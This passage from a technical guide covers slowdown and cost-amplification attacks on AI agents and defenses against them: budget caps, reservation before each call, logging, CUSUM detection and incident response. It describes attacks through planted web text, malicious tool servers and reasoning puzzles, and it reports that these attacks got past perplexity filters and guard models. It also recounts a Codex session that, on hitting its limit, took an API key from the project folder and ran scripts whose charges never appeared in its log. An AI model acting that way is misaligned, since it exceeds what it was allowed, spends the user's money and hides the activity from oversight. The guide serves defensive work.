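Spare capacity helps here too. Fill and Squeeze cost the attacker about 40% less at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight processors, an attack of the same strength no longer caused serious delays. They tested a server with default settings and no memory quota for each customer, so a commercial provider with stricter limits may be harder to attack.

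### What happens to a late result

The same delay can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. If an agent prepares a report overnight, nobody may notice that it took an hour instead of a minute, but a customer waiting that long in a chat window will probably leave.

Automatic retries can worsen the damage. Suppose an attack stretches a 10-second task to 31 seconds, and the calling application gives up after 30 seconds and retries twice. If the agent doesn't stop when the application gives up, it does 93 seconds of work over the three attempts and the user still gets no answer. With a 32-second deadline, the first attempt would have returned an answer after 31 seconds of work.

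For a robot or a car, the safest response to a late result may be to stop. Gu and colleagues point out that if a car is designed to stop safely, a SlowTrack delay might cause a loss of service instead of a collision. An attacker could then use the delay to strand the car, which is usually less dangerous than a collision but still a failure. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a fast lane, so a test should include the fallback and the situation in which the system would use it.

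## How to set limits on an agent's spending

A hard cap is a limit that software outside the model enforces by stopping work. It limits how much a slowdown attack can cost but doesn't prevent the attack. The operator has to decide what to count, whether the cap covers a single call or the whole organization, and what happens when an agent reaches it.

### What different limits guarantee

Gu and colleagues suggest giving each resource-intensive stage a "work budget" instead of trying to recognize every attack. A budget only works if the model can't exceed it, and several common ways of saving tokens don't stop the model from doing so.

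| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Outside software refuses further work | A maximum cost, but not a finished task |
| Statistical stopping rule | Software stops the model when more work seems unlikely to help, for example when several attempts agree | An average saving or error rate, if new inputs resemble those used to set the rule |
| Training for brevity | Training rewards correct answers that use fewer tokens | Nothing about any single run, though the average usually falls |
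| Instruction to be brief | The prompt asks for a short answer | Nothing |

An attacker looks for inputs the developer didn't plan for, so a guarantee about typical inputs doesn't cover an attack. An instruction to be brief also has to compete with the attacker's instructions. The last three methods are still worth using because they lower the bill for normal use. If they cut the usual output from 1,000 tokens to 250 while the cap stays at 16,000, the largest possible amplification factor rises from 16 to 64, but the maximum loss stays the same.

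### What to count, and at what level

A limit on one resource may not limit another. A step limit stops endless loops, but each step can cost almost any amount. A limit on money covers model and tool fees but not the user's waiting time. Without a limit on parallel agents, an agent with a $1.50 cap could start ten others with the same cap, and together they could spend $16.50. Operators therefore combine limits. *Bounded Autonomy*, for example, gives each task a token budget and also limits it to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, with two minutes for each tool call.

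The level at which a limit applies matters as much as its size. Suppose a company's support agent reads suppliers' web pages and answers 10,000 requests a day at 10 cents each. Planted text on one supplier's pages raises the cost of 1,000 of those requests to $1.20 each.

| Level | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 16,000 output tokens | Many long calls in one task |
| Task | $1.50 | Many tasks that each stay just below the cap |
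| Tool or source | $200 a day for tasks that read one supplier's pages | The same attack through another source |
| User | $5 a day | One expensive task for each of 1,000 users |
| Organization | $2,000 a day | Nothing, but reaching it stops the service for everyone |

The attack raises the company's daily bill from $1,000 to $2,100. The organization's cap would save only $100 of that, and every customer would lose the service for about the last hour of the day. The limit on the supplier's pages works better because it allows only about 166 expensive tasks, which cuts the extra cost from $1,100 to about $180. The other 834 requests then need another way to get an answer, such as letting the agent work without those pages.

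A limit can also fail to reduce spending if the system sends the excess requests to another server. When Gao and colleagues limited one server behind the LiteLLM gateway to a single request per minute, the gateway sent the second request to a fallback server. This keeps the service running, but the spending continues on the fallback. To limit the total bill, an operator needs a cap that covers both servers.

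### Limit the work before it happens

Gu and colleagues point out that a cap should limit the input to an expensive stage as well as its output. Suppose an agent's search finds 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, a model scores them all, and the agent reads the best five. The limit of five applies only after the model has read 500,000 tokens. Limiting the scoring stage to 50 documents reduces that to 25,000. Similarly, shortening an agent's final answer doesn't reduce the reasoning and tool calls that came before it, and software has to shorten a long tool result before the model reads it.

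A cap on the length of each response does limit work before it happens, but it is usually far above what a task needs. Llama-3.3-70B normally wrote 260 tokens per request in the ToolBench experiment. A cap of 16,000 tokens would still allow about 61 times as many in one response, and 369 times as many over six:

16,000 ÷ 260 ≈ 61.5

Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and on tool calls against their malicious tool server. Both kinds of limit capped the cost, but the attack used up whatever they allowed. The limit therefore determines how much is lost, so an operator should choose it as if every run might reach it.

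Zhou and colleagues also warn against relying on a limit on electrical power. Their attack sometimes raised total energy use several hundredfold by making the machines run for much longer, but it raised average power use only 1.4 to 2.2 times. They recommend limiting the tokens and shared memory that a whole session can use, and ending sessions that stop making progress.

### Check the budget before each call

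Software that adds up the bill only after each call can't enforce a hard cap, because by then the agent has already made the call that exceeds it. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for evidence of how often agent software fails to control spending, and kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed cases of overspending, and most of the rest are requests for a spending limit or developers' acknowledgements that their software lacks one. The largest group, 27 of the 110, involves retry loops.

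These reports describe faults rather than attacks. They also can't show how common overspending is, because Khan found them by searching for words such as "budget" and "runaway". A second search of 20 popular projects, chosen without those words, found similar reports in 12. Two people independently classified the original reports. They agreed closely on which were confirmed cases (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but only moderately on the causes (0.44), so the counts for each cause are rough.

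Khan's remedy is to reserve enough money for the most expensive outcome before each call:

reserved amount = estimated input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

If the reservation exceeds the remaining budget, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it makes the call and returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget. Suppose an agent has spent $1.45 of a $1.50 budget and its next call could cost up to 10 cents. The software would refuse that call. If it checked the budget only after the call, the total could reach $1.55.

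Khan compared this method with five existing ones on a task that falls into a retry loop, with a cap of 2 cents. Three count steps or turns, and the other two check the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's method never did. The runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they amount to little more than one result per method. Khan's method also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness, which is better evidence.

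Khan wrote the software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject programs that spend the same budget twice. A single agent doesn't need this check, since a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did equally well. The check matters more when several agents share a budget. In one test, three agents shared 60 units, and each call cost 23. In all 30 runs, the three agents checked the balance before any of them recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. A lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, prevented this. With the Rust version, a program containing this mistake won't compile, so preventing it doesn't depend on a programmer remembering the lock.

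Dividing a budget among agents can leave each with too little to start. When three agents got 20 units each, none could start, because the software reserved 31 units per call. With a total of 100 units, all three finished and spent 69 between them.

The guarantee depends on the cost estimate and the usage the provider reports. Khan also excludes reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This is a serious gap, since attacks such as OverThink raise that cost. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's setting for how much the model may reason.

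### Caps that cut off honest work

A cautious estimate leaves some of the budget unused. Khan's default method reserved 2.5 times the actual cost for a typical call and 6.2 times on average. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought this ratio close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan measured the effect on legitimate work by giving an agent 40 ordinary tasks and a total budget of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents. All 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so the software would have had to refuse some even with perfect cost estimates. The unspent money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price.

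A spending cap on each task affects difficult tasks most. In the company's slowdown test, ordinary tasks cost an average of 10 cents and 99% cost no more than 21 cents, but most of the difficult tasks cost between 60 cents and $1.40. The table shows how much an attacker could add to the daily bill by raising the cost of 1,000 tasks almost to the cap.

| Cap per task | Effect on honest tasks | Largest extra cost per day |
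|---|---|---|
| $0.21 | Stops about 1% of ordinary tasks and nearly all difficult ones | $110 |
| $0.50 | Stops most difficult tasks | $400 |
| $1.50 | Stops few honest tasks | $1,400 |

No single cap in the table both protects the difficult tasks and keeps the possible loss small. If difficult requests are easy to recognize in advance, the company can give them a higher cap. An attacker may then try to make ordinary requests look difficult, so the choice of cap should depend on something the attacker can't edit, such as the customer's contract. The company can also start every task with a small budget and release more as the agent makes progress.

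### Spending tied to verified progress

*Bounded Autonomy* describes a system that releases an agent's budget this way. Before a task begins, trusted software divides it into a fixed set of subtasks. Each subtask gets a token budget once, based on what similar work used in clean runs, and the agent can't renew it by retrying or changing its plan. All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each call, much as Khan's software does.

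When the agent finishes a subtask, the trusted software checks the company's own records. For a refund, for example, it looks for the refund in the order database instead of relying on what the agent or a tool reports. It releases the budget for the next subtask only after this check passes. It also replaces the old conversation with a short, structured handover, so planted text doesn't stay in the history for the rest of the task.

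An agent that runs out of money partway through a task may try again using a recovery fund. The fund holds 10% of the total budget, covers at most three attempts per task, and never refills.

The experiment used 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a public test set. It compared the full system with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the spending controls. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

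| Attack | Tokens, no controls | Tokens, with controls | Change in success rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Long messages added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of extra text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The controls worked best against the oversized tool result and added almost nothing to the cost of ordinary tasks. Results were similar for a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the oversized result used about 186,000 tokens instead of 720,000.

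In the attack where messages build up in the history, the controls saved tokens mainly by giving up on more tasks, which lowered the success rate from 57% to 43%. Dividing tokens by successes gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the controls and 482,000 without, so the company would have paid slightly more for each result. Under the false timeouts, the controls reduced tokens per completed task from 508,000 to 432,000.

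The recovery fund is essential to the design. It raised the success rate under the three attacks, averaged over all attack strengths, from 21–31% to 55–64%. A budget that only stopped the agent would have controlled costs but let the attacker ruin most of the work.

The evidence has several weaknesses:

- **There was no simple alternative for comparison.** A plain limit on the size of tool results might have stopped most of the damage from the oversized one. The experiment doesn't show how much the more complicated parts add.
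- **No attack aimed to stay within the budget.** All three attacks had fixed designs, and none made the agent write long filler as Zhou and colleagues' tool server did.
- **The total caps aren't published.** The system guarantees that spending stays below a cap, but readers can't tell how far above normal spending that cap was.
- **The method for setting budgets doesn't seem to fit the data.** With the published settings, the formula needs at least 19 training tasks, but one group had only three. It also needs the agent to complete roughly 95% of the training tasks, whereas the agent without controls completed only 45% of the banking test tasks. The paper doesn't explain how it set budgets in these cases.

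The approach also needs tasks whose progress software can check. For example, software can confirm in a database that a refund went through, but it can't look up how close an agent is to understanding a legal question. The approach protects only against attackers who control what the agent reads, not those who control the gateway or the company's records.

### Limits on a shared server

A provider has to protect other customers as well as its own budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine a fairer queue with a flexible limit on output. Their system compares each finished request's running time, memory use and length with those of normal requests, and lowers the user's score if the request looks like an attack. Users with low scores wait longer and get a lower output limit:

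output limit = minimum + (current score ÷ starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average output. If the average is 500 tokens and the maximum is 16,000, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a limit of 8,500, halfway between the minimum of 1,000 and the maximum. Above this limit, the system makes the stop token increasingly likely but doesn't cut the model off, so only the overall maximum is a hard cap.

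In a simulation with six open models, the system under attack completed up to about six times as many honest requests per minute as a server that handled requests in order of arrival. It also identified nearly all the attack requests. When there was no attack, however, the system made Llama-70B take 67% longer to finish the same honest requests, although Zhang and colleagues describe normal performance as preserved. The other five models ranged from 17–20% faster to 5% slower. New users begin with a full score, so an attacker who can open new accounts could probably escape the penalty.

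Gu and colleagues address that weakness with Bounded Escalation, their defense against GateDrain. GateDrain is an attack that alters images so that devices forward more work to a shared cloud server. Under the defense, each client gets an allowance of forwarded images that refills at 0.69 per second, about 1.5 times what an honest client uses. Signed-in clients go first in the queue, and the server reserves half of its 64 places for them. When the server refuses an image, the client uses the answer its own device already produced.

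The per-client allowance fails if the attacker uses many identities. In a simulation, 25 attackers each sent one image per second, which exceeded the allowance. When they split the same traffic among 250 identities, each identity sent 0.1 images per second and none exceeded it. The other protections still worked for signed-in clients, who missed a 100-millisecond deadline 0.1% of the time, but honest anonymous clients missed it 90.5% of the time.

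An optional limit on all anonymous clients together solves the delay but also blocks some honest requests. It allows about 15 images per second, while the attackers send 25 and the honest anonymous clients about 6. The server therefore refuses about half of the anonymous requests, and it can't distinguish honest requests from attacks. Gu and colleagues estimate that the refusals lower accuracy across all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%, because refused devices fall back on their own, less reliable answers.

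In a related test without the extra identities, the full set of limits reduced honest clients' p99 latency from 1.6–1.7 seconds to 100 milliseconds when requests arrived at random, and to 388 milliseconds when clients sent them simultaneously. A provider can avoid much of the harm to honest clients by requiring clients to sign in, if accounts are hard to create in bulk.

### What model providers limit

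Most limits that providers publish control how fast a customer can use a model, not the total bill. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the rate limits of three major providers. Anthropic limits each organization's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI also sets daily limits, and refuses requests once the customer reaches any one limit. Google's Vertex AI sets separate quotas for different measures, including tokens per minute.

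A rate limit caps spending, but often at a very high level. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, a limit of one million tokens per minute allows up to $14,400 of spending a day. A daily token limit is closer to a budget, because the limit times the price per token is the most that the tokens can cost in a day.

Some provider controls stop the spending itself. Khan describes budget actions on Amazon's Bedrock service that withdraw access when spending crosses a threshold. These actions can't give each agent in a session its own budget or limit spending across several providers, so an operator who needs either has to add a gateway or a budget check.

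A setting called a "budget" may block further requests once the money is spent, or it may only send an email. An operator can find out which by setting a one-dollar budget on a test account and continuing to send requests after spending it. The test should run for several hours, because a control that relies on delayed billing records may stop the agent long after it has passed the limit.

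## How to detect and respond to waste in a deployed agent

A slowdown attack that stays below a hard cap can continue for months unless someone notices it. Detecting it requires records of how the agent spends its time and money.

### What to log for each step

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, urges security teams to monitor behavior in real time. To find waste, an operator needs a record of every step, because a session's total cost doesn't show which steps were expensive.

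| What to record | What it helps find |
|---|---|
| Tokens of each kind, the model and its reasoning setting | Which part of the bill grew, and whether a more expensive model caused it |
| Start and end times | Slow tools, and work that continues after the task is done |
| Tool, server and version | The supplier behind the extra work |
| Arguments of each call | Repeated calls |
| Size of each result | Long text that the agent will reread at every later step |
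| Pages and documents read | A source that several expensive sessions have in common |
| Task type and parent task | The full cost of a job split among several agents |
| Evidence of progress | Spending that achieves nothing |

*5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, shows why the log should record the model and the parent task. The user had set up cheaper models for routine jobs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but every sub-agent ran on the main agent's model with high reasoning effort. The user's weekly allowance fell from 100% to 69% within a few hours, and the cause was visible only in the session logs.

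Operators should judge progress by results they can check independently, such as a changed database record or a passed test, rather than by what the agent or its tools report. The malicious tool server that Zhou and colleagues built sent notices that the job was advancing, so a log that counted those notices would have shown steady progress.

The log should also come from software outside the agent. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, another forum post, describes a user who split an image and video job among ten Codex sessions. One session reached its subscription limit, took a key for OpenAI's pay-per-use service from the project folder, and wrote scripts that used it. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and cost about $453. Codex's request log showed none of them, so the user learned about them from the billing page. The bill for July was $812, although the user had set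 a $600 limit.

Arguments and results often contain customers' personal data. An operator can delete the full text after a few days and keep only sizes, costs and a fingerprint of each call for later comparison.

### Compare each task with others of its kind

Each type of task needs its own cost baseline, because a $1.20 session may be normal for a contract dispute but not for a question about opening hours. The operator's software should assign the type before the agent reads any outside text. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that gets an ordinary question classified as a more expensive type.

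A single baseline for all tasks can hide a lot of waste. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyzes an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. In 52 of them (1.4%), Codex ran in "goal mode", which restarts the model after every turn until it reaches a goal. Those sessions used half of all input tokens, about 72 times as many per session as the others. If they were also the 52 largest sessions, a baseline set at the archive's 99th percentile would be the size of a goal-mode session. An ordinary session could then grow many times larger without exceeding it.

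The baseline should come from a period with no known attack and stay fixed until someone reviews it. If it updates automatically, a slowly growing attack becomes part of the baseline. A new model version or a price change requires a new baseline.

### Signals within a session

A high cost per unit of progress is the most direct sign of waste. Suppose a refund has four stages that software can verify, and each normally costs 3 cents. If the agent has spent 30 cents since it last completed a stage, something is probably wrong, even though its total spending is far below a $1.50 cap.

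The number of calls alone is a poorer signal of waste. In the forum post *GPT-5.6*, a user reports that Codex made about 25,000 calls in one session and produced nothing, apparently because the program was stuck in a restart loop. Larger jobs earlier that month had made more calls and finished normally. A call limit low enough to catch the faulty session would also have flagged those jobs.

Repeated calls are another useful sign of waste, but software that looks only for exact copies will miss many of them. In the tool attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, a call may differ from the previous one only in a counter. Removing numbers and dates before comparing calls solves this. The software should also compare each call with every earlier call in the session, because a loop may pass through several tools before it returns to the first.

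Agents that aren't under attack also repeat calls, for example to check whether a long job has finished. Such a check is cheap early in a session but becomes expensive as the context grows. Relux Works found that the agent reread hundreds of thousands of tokens of context for each check. At an assumed 30 cents per million cached tokens, a hundred checks with a 300,000-token context cost $9.

A sudden rise in input tokens per step usually comes from the result the agent has just read. The number should fall when the software compresses the history. *OpenAI要给Codex、ChatGPT Work付费用户集体回血了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a fault in which Codex kept old images when it compressed its history. The history stayed so long that it could immediately trigger another compression. Fixing the fault cut the related usage by about 10% for people who worked with many images.

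Tracking each tool's share of spending helps the operator locate the source of the waste. A tool that normally accounts for 15% of the cost but now accounts for 60% deserves a closer look. That share should include the reasoning that follows the tool's result, because a puzzle planted in the result lengthens the reasoning, not the call. To check a web page or document, the operator can compare sessions that read it with similar sessions that didn't.

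### Slow drift across many sessions

An attacker can also add so little to each session that none looks unusual. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small increases that persist:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + latest average − normal average − allowance)

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation. Suppose sessions normally cost 10 cents, and the operator averages the cost of each batch of 100. The allowance is 0.5 cents, and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 4 cents. An attack that begins with the fourth batch raises the average by about 1.5 cents.

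| Batch | Average cost | Average minus 10.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2¢ | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.7¢ | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.4¢ | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.4¢ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 11.9¢ | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 11.2¢ | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 11.7¢ | 1.2 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off after 400 attacked sessions, which have cost about $6 extra. A rule that triggered only when a batch averaged more than 12 cents per session would not have gone off. At 10,000 sessions a day, the undetected attack would cost an extra $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year.

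An attack that adds less than the allowance will usually go undetected, but it can cost at most $50 a day. The sum also rises for harmless reasons, such as a product launch that brings harder questions. Keeping a separate sum for each task type and source makes the cause easier to find.

### Why existing detectors miss these attacks

Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of detector on their malicious tool server. The simplest was a perplexity filter, which blocks text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. A score of 13 means the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 13 equally likely tokens at each step.

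The researchers set the threshold at the highest score of any ordinary tool description. They then scored both the user's request and the tool's first reply, and used the higher score.

| Scoring model | Threshold | OverThink puzzle | Malicious tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 | 17.2 | 13.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.6 | 15.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 18.8 | 15.1 |

The attack's text was far more predictable than it needed to be to pass the threshold. A lower threshold might have caught it but would also have blocked some ordinary tool text, and the published scores don't show how much.

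The other two kinds examined what the agent did. In one, the model checked whether to abort its own behavior. In the other, two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the whole session and judged whether it was safe. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the sessions attacked through the tool server, although they often flagged sessions with an OverThink puzzle. The puzzle was in the user's request and had nothing to do with the task, whereas the tool server presented its long calls as a required part of the job.

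Prompts that lengthen reasoning can also pass such checks. Liu and colleagues report that over 98% of ReasoningBomb's prompts got past the detectors they tested.

These detectors look for strange, harmful or irrelevant text, so they can miss an instruction to check a result again, whose only harm is the extra time and computation it takes.

A simple cost threshold would have done much better in the tool-server experiment. On ToolBench, Llama-3.3-70B's average output under attack was 315 times longer than normal, far above a threshold of, say, ten times the normal length. Zhou and colleagues recommend baselines of normal behavior for this reason. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but then each session costs the victim much less.

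An attacker can also slow down a monitoring model, and Gu and colleagues list guardrails among the shared resources where an attack burdens other users.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack. A detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of honest sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it will flag 0.9 attacks on average and about 100 honest sessions:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

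If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, a company with 10,000 sessions a day needs about 17 hours of review a day to find one attack. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 1%, while reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 honest sessions would raise it to 47%.

Requiring a second signal helps if the two signals are independent. With the same error rates, applying a second detector to the flagged sessions would leave 0.81 attacks and one honest session, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a difficult task can set off several signals at once. Lee and colleagues found that models sometimes entered long loops on very hard programming problems without any attack, and they left such problems out of their experiment.

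Grouping alarms by source is more promising because one poisoned page can affect many sessions. If 100 false alarms a day are spread evenly over 50 suppliers, each supplier gets about two, so 20 in a day for one supplier would be very unlikely by chance. Alarms are also more likely to be real during an attack, when a much larger share of sessions is affected. If the agent reads the poisoned page in 1,000 of the day's 10,000 sessions, the same detector flags 900 attacks and 90 normal sessions, so 91% of the alarms are real.

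### Accidents and theft can look the same

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from the Mandiant report. A global financial company used an agent to correct anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered the same report for a security news site.

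No attacker was involved, but a malicious tool that returned false errors could have produced the same log, which showed repeated calls to a failing tool and no progress.

Codex had similar faults. According to 机器之心's article, OpenAI found that the agent sometimes kept working after reaching its goal, or kept retrying a broken tool. In some cases this used 15% to 70% of a user's weekly allowance. OpenAI listed eight kinds of fault and estimated that fixing them would make the same allowance last 10% to 50% longer. OpenAI found the faults after reviewing thousands of user complaints, which suggests that its own monitoring hadn't been enough.

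Stolen account access can also cause sudden spending. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who sell access to victims' AI accounts, which has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Stolen keys produce charges that don't appear in the agent's log, but scripts written by the agent can too, as Codex's did in the forum user's case.

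| What the operator sees | Possible attack | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls to a failing tool | A tool that returns false errors | A corrupted record |
| Work that continues after the goal | A tool that demands more checks | A fault in the agent's stopping rule |
| Charges missing from the agent's log | A stolen key | A script that the agent wrote |
| Higher cost in every sub-agent | Planted text in a shared document | The wrong model setting |

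A wrong guess about the cause could lead a company to drop an honest supplier or keep a malicious one.

### Caps or detection

Churchill argues that a dashboard can't replace a cap because it only reports money already spent. In the $50,000 case, the agent spent more than $830 a minute. If an alarm had gone off after one minute and a person had taken ten more to respond, the agent would have spent about $9,000 by then. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped it after about $670.

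Bills arrive even later, since cloud billing runs about a day behind an agent's spending (Wiggers, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*). A three-person agency received a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers stole its keys.

A cap also works without recognizing the attack, and it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. But Gu and colleagues warn that limits can make a system less useful or less fair.

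Detection is useful because a cap leaves the source of the waste in place. In the earlier support-agent example, planted text cost the company $1,100 a day without ever triggering the cap. Detection can find the pages that contain the text, and removing them ends the loss without blocking legitimate work. A lower cap would stop legitimate tasks that are difficult.

Spending caps are more urgent than detection because an agent can spend money faster than a person can respond. Detection is worth adding when possible losses below the cap exceed the cost of reviewing alarms. At $1,100 a day, even 17 hours of daily review might pay for itself during an attack, but it would be hard to justify for the rest of the year. Reviewing only groups of alarms from the same source takes much less time.

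Churchill's claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the accounting fault is too strong. A test with broken tools, like the false timeouts in the *Bounded Autonomy* experiment, might well have revealed that the agent didn't stop when it should have.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator should usually slow a flagged task rather than stop it, because most single alarms are false and stopping every flagged task would hurt more customers than it protects. The operator can limit the agent to a few calls a minute and block new sub-agents while someone checks. If the agent is spending quickly or changing live records, the operator should stop it at once. If charges are missing from the log, the operator should revoke the API key.

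If a pause lasts long enough for the cached history to expire, rereading 400,000 tokens at $3 per million costs $1.20 instead of 12 cents.

The operator needs to **save the agent's state**: the conversation, the model version and settings, every tool result, and copies of the pages the agent read. The operator also needs the tool descriptions, since Zhou and colleagues' server carried part of its attack in them. Links aren't enough, because an attacker can change a page or a tool within minutes.

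To check whether a page or tool is causing the waste, the operator can run the task several times with it and several times without it. These runs should take place in an isolated copy of the system that can't send messages or change real records. If the task costs about $1.20 with a supplier's page and 10 cents without it, the page is almost certainly the cause. If the task still costs $1.20 without the page, the task may be difficult, or the cause may be elsewhere.

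Some tasks need the information on the suspect page, so a clean copy of the page makes a fairer comparison than no page. A loop may also involve several tools, so removing one at a time might not break it. Lee and colleagues, for example, spread their loop over three servers. The operator can start by removing every recently added tool, then restore them one by one.

A replay shows what caused the waste, but not whether anyone intended it. A careless developer can write a tool that requires too many checks, and an honest supplier's website may contain text that someone else planted.

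**Removing the source** means disconnecting the tool or deleting the document, including copies in search indexes, saved summaries and the agent's long-term memory. The operator can then check the log for other sessions that used it. Sessions still running may have the planted text in their history and need to be restarted without it. The operator should also exclude the affected sessions from the baseline.

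**The operator should tell those affected.** Customers need to know if their tasks were late or wrong, or if they paid for the extra work. The supplier may not know that someone has altered its pages, and the provider may refund some of the charges. OpenAI reset the usage limits of all paying Codex and ChatGPT Work users when it announced its fixes. In the accounting case, the operator would also notify the people whose transactions the agent disrupted.
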